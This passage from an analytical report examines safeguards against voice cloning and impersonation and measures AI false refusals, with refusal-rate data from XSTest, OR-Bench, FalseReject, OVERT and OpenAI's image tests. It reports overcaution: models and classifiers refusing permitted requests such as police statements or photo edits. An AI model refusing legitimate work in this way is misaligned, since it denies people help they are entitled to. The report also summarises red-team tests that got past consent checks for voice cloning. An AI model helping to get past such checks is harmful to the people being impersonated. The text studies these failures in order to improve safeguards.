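In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, including clips in which the model copied a voice from the prompt. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one flagged clip in 25 was normal. If half of the test clips were departures, the classifier also flagged about 4% of the normal clips. At that rate, most of its blocks in ordinary use would be mistakes, because departures are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that it was needlessly ending some conversations in languages other than English.

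The classifier compares the output with one approved voice, so it protects a private individual's voice just as well as a public figure's. But someone can still use a preset voice to read out a cruel or fraudulent message. A parent in Minnesota told the American non-profit Consumer Reports about a phone call in which their daughter seemed to be crying hysterically, while a tracking app showed that she was at home. The account doesn't establish that the voice was cloned, and a frightened parent might have mistaken any sobbing young woman for their daughter.

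In July 2026, OpenAI introduced its GPT-Live voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers tried to make the models impersonate people without the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI described the models' behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default" and concentrated on other risks, such as sexual content and self-harm. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the testers made or how many succeeded, and it gives no new figures for a classifier that detects departures from a preset voice.

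OpenAI no longer restricts developers to preset voices. According to its current guide to custom voices, eligible customers can clone a voice from a recording if they provide proof of consent. Any developer can also create a voice from a written description without a consent recording, though OpenAI tells them not to ask for imitations of named people. Written descriptions are probably a much smaller threat to a private person than recordings, because a description like "a woman in her forties with a light Scottish accent" fits thousands of people.

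### Refusing to name a speaker

A user might upload a recording of a call to a radio programme and ask who the caller was. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone by their voice, famous or not, but allowed it to use what the speaker said. The model can repeat the caller's name if she gives it, and if she recites "four score and seven years ago", it can attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln.

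| What the model should do | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to name the speaker | Refused 83% of the time | Refused 98% of the time |
| Answer, as with a famous quotation | Answered 70% of the time | Answered 83% of the time |

Training cut the failures to refuse from 17% to 2%. The released model still got 17% of the permitted requests wrong, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when the result of an error is an unidentified quotation.

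These results don't separate private speakers from famous ones. A model's training data may include many recordings of a celebrity's voice but probably none of the radio caller's, so refusing to identify most private speakers mainly prevents a wrong guess.

Testers also examined speaker identification in GPT-Live, but OpenAI published no refusal rate for it. The closest figures are for a broader category called "personal data". On difficult cases drawn from real conversations, the main GPT-Live model scored 0.96, the same as the model it replaced. On artificial prompts, it scored 0.97, up from 0.90. A model could score this well if it refused to give out home addresses but still named people from their voices.

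### Lists of blocked voices

ElevenLabs, one of the best-known voice-cloning companies, blocks certain voices. In January 2024, someone used its tools to fake a call from President Joe Biden to voters in New Hampshire. GZERO Media reports that ElevenLabs banned the account, then created a list of "no-go" voices that at first covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* describes a longer list of hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities.

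ElevenLabs' list of no-go voices doesn't include private people because the company designed it for a different problem. *What are No-Go Voices?* says the list covers "prominent public figures" and is part of an effort to stop misinformation. ElevenLabs had already banned impersonating private people without their consent when it introduced the list, but the ban doesn't help its software recognise their voices.

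Extending the list to everyone would be impractical for the same reasons as a list of everyone's faces. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page mentions blocking "other high risk voices" besides celebrities', but doesn't explain which ones.

It's also unclear how well such blocks protect famous people. OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, tried to copy eight politicians' voices with six tools. The group concluded that the tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections". That was in May 2024, and ElevenLabs has since expanded its list.

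In April 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs to ask what percentage of attempts to clone a listed voice it stops in real time. She also asked how many nonconsensual clones of any kind the company detected only after a user had made them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The second answer would be far more useful for private people, since nobody has published a comparable figure for them.

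A private person can report unauthorised use of their voice afterwards through a form linked from ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026). ElevenLabs also offers a public classifier that estimates whether its own tools made a clip. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* tested the classifier on a single cloned clip, which the classifier correctly identified with 98% certainty. But a target needs a copy of the audio to use the classifier, and phone calls usually aren't recorded.

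ElevenLabs could add a private person's voice to its blocked list whenever that person proves that someone has cloned it, which would keep the list short. The policy mentions removing content and suspending accounts, but not adding cloned voices to the list.

### A statement read by the speaker

A service can ask the person whose voice it will copy to read a consent statement aloud. Software transcribes the recording to check the words, then compares the voice with the sample that the user wants to clone. The service only needs to verify that the two voices match, so it doesn't need to know the speaker's name or keep a database of voices.

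In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular services took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. The researchers tried to copy a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. The employee was unlikely to be on any blocked list, so this test is more relevant to private people than the tests with politicians.

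| Service | Evidence of consent required in March 2025 | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Attestation | Free |
| ElevenLabs | Attestation | $5 |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | $1 |
| Descript | A consent statement read aloud | Free |

Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that the researchers easily made clones with the four services that asked only for an attestation. NBC Miami counts five services with weak safeguards, because the researchers also got past Resemble AI's live recording requirement. It describes Descript's safeguard as "somewhat effective", though Proof News had made a clone with Descript the year before.

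ElevenLabs already had a stronger check for some customers. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that, in response to Consumer Reports, the company listed a "voice CAPTCHA" among its safeguards, along with customer screening and blocked voices. According to Proof News, in 2024 the CAPTCHA applied to the $99-a-month version but not the $5 one. ElevenLabs' current safety page still mentions technological verification only for Professional Voice Cloning, so people using the cheaper tool may still only need to tick a box.

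Speechify seems to have changed its procedure without making it much safer. When the Consumer Federation of America and UCLA law students tested it for their July 2026 complaint, Speechify asked for a recording of a set script, a step that Brookman's account of the 2025 test doesn't mention. But the software didn't check whether the recording matched the script. The user then ticked a box to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. The testers tried the voices of one public figure and one private individual, and found no effective safeguard for either. They wrote the complaint to persuade regulators to act, so its legal conclusions are one-sided, but the test is easy to repeat.

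OpenAI sets stricter conditions for cloning a voice from a recording. A customer first needs the company's approval. The speaker then reads a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The system rejects any reading that departs from the wording and any voice sample from a different speaker. OpenAI publishes no error rates for these checks.

Because the sentence is always the same, it can't show that the speaker recorded it for this request. Brookman recommends a unique script for each clone, which would be better evidence. Microsoft has the speaker state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so the speaker would at least learn who wants to copy it.

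None of these statements limits what the clone can say afterwards. Suppose a woman agrees to a clone so that her husband can correct mistakes in their podcast. After they separate, he could use it to fake her confession to an affair, even though every consent check had worked. A service could reduce this risk by giving her an account where she can hear new recordings and withdraw her permission, as Sora did for people's faces.

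### Checking the script

Consumer Reports also recommends that services block scripts that contain sexual or other harmful content, or phrases common in fraud. This check is fairly easy to run because the service has the exact words before it generates any audio. It would probably have caught the racist remarks in the forged recording of the Maryland principal, if the recording was made with a tool that works from a script.

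Many scams also use similar stories. The letters from Joint Economic Committee member Hassan describe a man who was imprisoned for helping to take about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Callers had convinced the families that their relatives were in trouble, and victims said the callers had used AI to copy a loved one's voice. A tearful grandchild asking for bail money is a familiar enough story for a classifier to recognise.

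Speechify apparently had no such check. The Consumer Federation of America gave it several scripts based on known scams, and it read all of them without a warning. It also repeated the message from the fake Biden call in a copy of Biden's voice, even though that message had already led to a prosecution.

A script check misses harm that depends on who seems to be speaking. It would allow the colleague's false resignation and a friendly message asking an ex to come outside. Script checks also work less well for live voice conversion, in which software changes the user's voice in real time. The service has no script to check in advance and must assess the words as the user says them.

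A service could make the check more useful by considering the voice. "Grandma, I've been arrested and I need $5,000" is a reasonable line for a radio play in a stock voice. If the voice is cloned from someone other than the account holder, the service would be justified in holding the audio until it has confirmed that person's consent.

### What a strict rule would block

Allowing only preset voices would end some valuable uses of cloning. ElevenLabs' safety page lists one such use, giving a voice back to people who can no longer speak because of an accident or illness. Someone with a progressive disease can read a consent statement if she starts early enough. If she waits too long, she may have plenty of old recordings but be unable to read the statement, and the service would reject her clone even though she requested it herself.

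A staff member could confirm her consent on a video call while she types her answers. Respeecher, which mainly serves film and game companies, already handles every clone individually. According to Proof News, it requires a signed agreement and warns that extra security checks and development work may make a clone expensive. A service for patients would presumably have to absorb some of that cost.

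Dubbing is easier to accommodate, because an actor can read a statement and sign a contract before the studio translates her lines. The script check is more of a problem, because a thriller may need a convincing ransom call. The service would have to relax the check for studios that can show a contract.

The hardest requests involve people who have died. Someone who knows they are dying can record a statement for their family, but most people leave only voicemails and home videos. Without a statement, the service would have to rely on relatives, who may disagree, and ask for documents showing who can decide on the dead person's behalf. Even with those documents, it could limit the clone to reading a few approved texts, such as bedtime stories. This would disappoint families who wanted to talk with the clone, but it would also make the clone much less useful to a relative trying to get money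 from the dead person's widow.

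## False refusals and their cost

A strict rule on cloned voices turns away patients and bereaved families. Safeguards for text and pictures also turn away people with good reasons, because an innocent request about a private individual often contains the same details as a hostile one.

### Innocent requests that look hostile

A woman drafting a police statement about her ex has to name him, say where he lives and quote the threats he sent her. A classifier that looks for names, addresses and threats would find all three in her draft.

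*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) compared how often AI systems refused requests for text that excuses domestic abuse, and found rates from 0% to 96.6%. When the researchers added wording about the law and harm, even systems that had never refused began refusing nearly every time. The study didn't measure false refusals, but it gives a reason to expect them. A victim's police statement is full of legal terms and descriptions of harm, so a system may refuse to help write it, while an abuser who wants help with a self-pitying message to his wife has no need to mention the law.

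A manager's formal warning names an employee, lists his failings, and could get him fired. The scored reports on Jane Doe had much the same professional tone, so a filter strict enough to block them might well block a fair warning too. Instead of refusing, a model could ask the manager for dates and examples, and leave room for the employee's reply.

A memoirist's chapter about her father's drinking describes a real, private person who didn't agree to appear in her book and will probably be humiliated by the chapter. Unlike a novelist, she can't say she invented him. But she is also describing her own childhood, and a chatbot that won't help her do that is of little use to her.

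A refusal is false only if the provider's own rules allow the request. In March 2025, OpenAI's rules banned editing photos of children, so parents who were refused when they tried to remove a lamp post from behind their own daughter did not receive a false refusal. Blocking a photo of a 25-year-old aunt because the system mistook her for a child would be a false refusal. In both cases, the family can't edit its photo. A provider can therefore lower its false refusal rate by writing a stricter rule, without helping anyone whose photo it blocks.

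### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose users make 1,000,000 requests about private people, and 1,000 of these are hostile. A filter blocks 95% of the hostile requests and 2% of the innocent ones. (These figures are invented.)

The filter catches 950 hostile requests and misses 50. It also refuses 2% of the other 999,000 requests, which is 19,980. Its precision is:

950 / (950 + 19,980) = 4.5%

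More than 95% of the filter's refusals go to people who did nothing wrong, even though it decides correctly on 98% of all requests. Innocent requests outnumber hostile ones by so much that a small error rate among them produces far more refusals than the hostile requests do.

Improving the recall barely helps. A filter that caught all 1,000 hostile requests would still have a precision of only 4.8%. Cutting the share of innocent requests that it blocks makes much more difference:

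| Innocent requests wrongly blocked | Number of people refused in error | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |

Precision also depends on how common hostile requests are. If one request in 100 were hostile instead of one in 1,000, the original filter's precision would be 32%. The hostile share is presumably far higher still among requests to undress someone in an uploaded photo, so a strict filter makes relatively few mistakes on those requests.

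Whether a filter with low precision is worth using depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the harm its false refusals do. The filter in the example refuses about 21 innocent requests for each hostile one it stops. A woman can lose her job over a fake nude, which is clearly worse than 21 people having to edit their holiday photos elsewhere. But refusing to help 21 people with a complaint, a warning or a police statement may well do more harm than one nasty letter, especially since its sender could have written it himself.

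### Asking a question or offering something else

For some requests that a filter flags, a provider could ask what the text is for or offer a version that would be hard to misuse, instead of refusing.

Suppose that 10% of the innocent users give up when the system asks them a question, and that 30% of the hostile users it flags lie well enough to get what they want. Suppose also that a safe alternative would suit 80% of the innocent users and be useless to the hostile ones. The original filter would then produce these results:

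| Response to a flagged request | Innocent users who go without | Hostile users who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 19,980 | 50 |
| Ask a question | 1,998 | 335 |
| Offer a safe alternative | 3,996 | 50 |

Asking a question helps nearly 18,000 innocent people and lets 285 more hostile requests through, or about 63 people helped for each additional hostile request. That seems worthwhile for letters but not for home addresses, because nobody can take back an address once it is revealed.

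A safe alternative does well in the table only because the example assumes that it's useless to hostile users. This is sometimes realistic, as when a model helps a resident record what they saw Martin do instead of calling him a thief, but a request for a picture of a colleague in her underwear has no comparable alternative.

Anthropic uses conversations about tracking and surveillance to test how its models handle requests that develop over several turns. Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns early, which also helps innocent users, because a question at the start is less annoying than a refusal after they have explained their whole situation.

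Alternatives to refusal can miss what the user wanted. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of false refusals by image generators, used a language model to reword harmless prompts that the generators tended to refuse. The rewording reduced refusals but kept the original meaning for only 66.2% of prompts that touched on sexual content and 44.0% of those that touched on illegal activities.

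A system can also hide a false refusal by changing what the user asked for. If the memoirist asks for a drawing of her father throwing a plate and gets a quiet family dinner, the system hasn't openly refused, and she may not know why the picture is wrong. The thinking mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0 makes such substitutions and could make one when the request was acceptable. A count of refusals would miss that mistake. Telling the user what changed would at least let her object.

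The wording of a refusal also matters, particularly to someone in distress. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, professionals suggested that a chatbot acknowledge the user's feelings before referring them elsewhere. They accepted that a referral can feel like abandonment, but thought letting a chatbot handle a crisis was riskier. The balance is different for the woman with the police statement, because she wants help with writing, which a chatbot does well. A refusal that gives her only a helpline number doesn't provide that help.

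### The trade-off in OpenAI's March 2025 tests

OpenAI measured both kinds of error when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o. It first tested only the checks on prompts and finished pictures, then added the chat model's own refusals. Some test prompts came from human red-teamers, who try to make a system break its rules, some were synthetic, and some reflected realistic use.

| Test prompts | Unsafe results: checks alone | Unsafe results: with chat refusals | False refusals: checks alone | False refusals: with chat refusals |
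|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-team, all topics | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Human red-team, erotic | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Human red-team, violent, abusive or hateful | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Synthetic, all topics | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red-team prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and raised false refusals by 8.5 points. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, which includes the bullying pictures most relevant to private people, unsafe results fell by 3.8 points and false refusals rose by 12.2, so one in five allowed requests was refused. In that group, false refusals rose about three points for each point that unsafe results fell, compared with about five overall.

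False refusals were far rarer on the realistic prompts, probably because most ordinary requests don't come close to breaking a rule. Red-teamers test the limits, so even their permitted requests tend to resemble forbidden ones. The many requests for things like a picture of a birthday cake, which are in no danger of a false refusal, lower the average. The request from the woman with the police statement is closer to the red-teamers' requests, so the realistic rate would probably understate her chances of a refusal.

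Oddly, the unsafe rate was higher on realistic prompts than on the red-team ones. OpenAI gives no explanation, but it may have tuned its checks against the tricks red-teamers use and missed some plainer requests. The realistic test also used only text prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the system wrongly refused to edit a family's photos.

Even if the filter in the invented example blocked just 0.7% of innocent requests, it would wrongly refuse about 7,000 people, and only 12% of its refusals would be correct.

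These results are out of date, since OpenAI has replaced the system several times. There don't seem to be newer figures on the same question. OpenAI gives no false refusal rate for Images 2.5 or Images 2.0. The tests of both models used only prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, so they included no innocent requests that could be wrongly refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI achieved its low rates of unsafe pictures by refusing more requests from families and memoirists.

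Anthropic publishes the rate at which its models refuse harmless text requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's reports, states that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The mistaken refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle requests about private people.

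### Refusals triggered by a name or a resemblance

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that its replies stopped with an error whenever they were about to include the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block. A few other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery.

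Blocking a name is a crude way to protect someone from false claims, because the block applies to everybody who shares the name and to every kind of request. A teacher called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to write a CV with his name at the top. And if a stalker persuaded a provider to block his name, the woman he was stalking couldn't use the chatbot to draft an application for a restraining order against him.

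Developers have complained about similar problems with Google's filter for prominent people. These are anecdotes from support forums, mostly with no confirmed cause, and people whose requests went through had no reason to post. They can show what kinds of mistakes to look for, but not how common they are.

*Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a forum post by mkcoder, describes a request for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Google's system filtered out every image, although the developer had set it to block only high-risk content. Someone replied that the model might have linked the name with a known person, but was evidently guessing, since they also listed the words "determined" and "sharp suit" as possible causes.

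Another user, VASANTH_JANY, complained that Google's video tool had begun to reject invented characters as "prominent people" after accepting the same ones several times. The complaint is weak evidence because the user forgot to fill in a template, so the complaint still lists two possible sources for the character images, "fully AI-generated" or the user's own custom images. An invented face can still resemble a celebrity's by chance, just as a face search can match two strangers.

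The third complaint involves a real celebrity. Xerost, in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, describes a service for making short videos with an artist who had signed a licence for AI-generated content. Google's system rejected the artist's photo at upload. If this account is accurate, the filter identified the artist correctly, but the developer had no way to submit the licence. The developer asked whether Google had a review process and was told to contact a sales representative. Google does approve some projects that depict celebrities, so a route may exist, but it was evidently hard to find.

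This filter does not benefit private people and can block their legitimate requests. For example, it may stop a school secretary from editing her own photo because she looks like an actress.

### What benchmarks of false refusal test

Researchers measure false refusals with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, such as how to make one's wife "explode with laughter". Two of the ten question types concern privacy. One covers information about public people and institutions, such as the address of the White House, and the other covers information about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

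GPT-4 flatly refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters but only 8% of those about public people and institutions. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refused to say where Rishi Sunak's office was while he was Britain's prime minister. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to models focusing too much on what a question asks for and too little on whom it concerns.

Newer models rarely refuse harmless requests by mistake. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for six newer models on *XSTest* and two harder successors. The table counts refusals that the models themselves wrote.

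| Model | *XSTest* | *OR-Bench*, hard subset | *FalseReject* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.4% on *XSTest* means that it refused one of 250 questions, so it refused at most one of the 25 about fictional characters. GPT-4 had refused 13 of those 25. Models still score differently on the harder benchmarks, but the prompts in them are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's 45% refusal rate on such prompts therefore does not mean that it refuses 45% of ordinary requests.

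*OR-Bench* (2024) originally gave separate results for harassment and privacy. In its hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 97.8% of harmless prompts about harassment and 90.2% of those about privacy. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o refused 7.3% and 22.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B refused 2.4% and 4.5%. All of these models are obsolete, and the 2026 results aren't broken down by topic.

Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across the 32 models tested for *OR-Bench*, the rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.898 for image generators. But the trade-off can vary a lot between models. In another *OR-Bench* test, an instruction to be both helpful and safe made GPT-3.5 Turbo reject about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. The same instruction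 made Mistral Large reject about 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones.

The 2026 results show a similar difference between models. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly refused less than half as many *FalseReject* prompts as GPT-5 mini. It refused nearly as many harmful prompts in one set (94.9% against 97.4%), but considerably fewer in another (82.2% against 94.2%).

*OVERT*, which tests image generation, has a category for individuals' private information. The version of DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless prompts in this category and 93% of the harmful ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The version for developers refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts and 55% of the harmful ones, so it distinguished between them much better but still accepted nearly half of the harmful prompts. Both versions are from 2025 or earlier, and the test didn't include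 uploaded photos.

None of these benchmarks gives a score for innocent requests about a particular private person, such as a police statement about an ex or a warning to an employee. *XSTest* uses public and fictional people, and a typical *OR-Bench* question is about legitimate ways to protect one's assets "from being discovered", which involves no other person. Researchers could easily fill this gap without exposing anyone by writing realistic police statements, warnings and memoir chapters about invented people, because a model usually can't tell an unfamiliar real name from an invented one.

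They would also need to record which part of the system refused. Claude Opus 5 itself refused only 6.2% of the hard *OR-Bench* prompts, but a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%, nearly three-quarters of all the refusals. On *FalseReject*, the classifier's blocks raised the share of harmless prompts that failed from 15.7% to 28.7%. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has among the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model, but this describes the model's own replies better than the combined results of the model and classifier.

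Anthropic accepts that its classifiers for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless uses, and says they are more likely to trigger than those for Opus 5. It attributes this to the model's hacking ability, so probably few of these blocks involve private people. But if a provider used the same kind of classifier against harassment, and it blocked the woman's police statement before the model received it, the model couldn't ask her what the statement was for.
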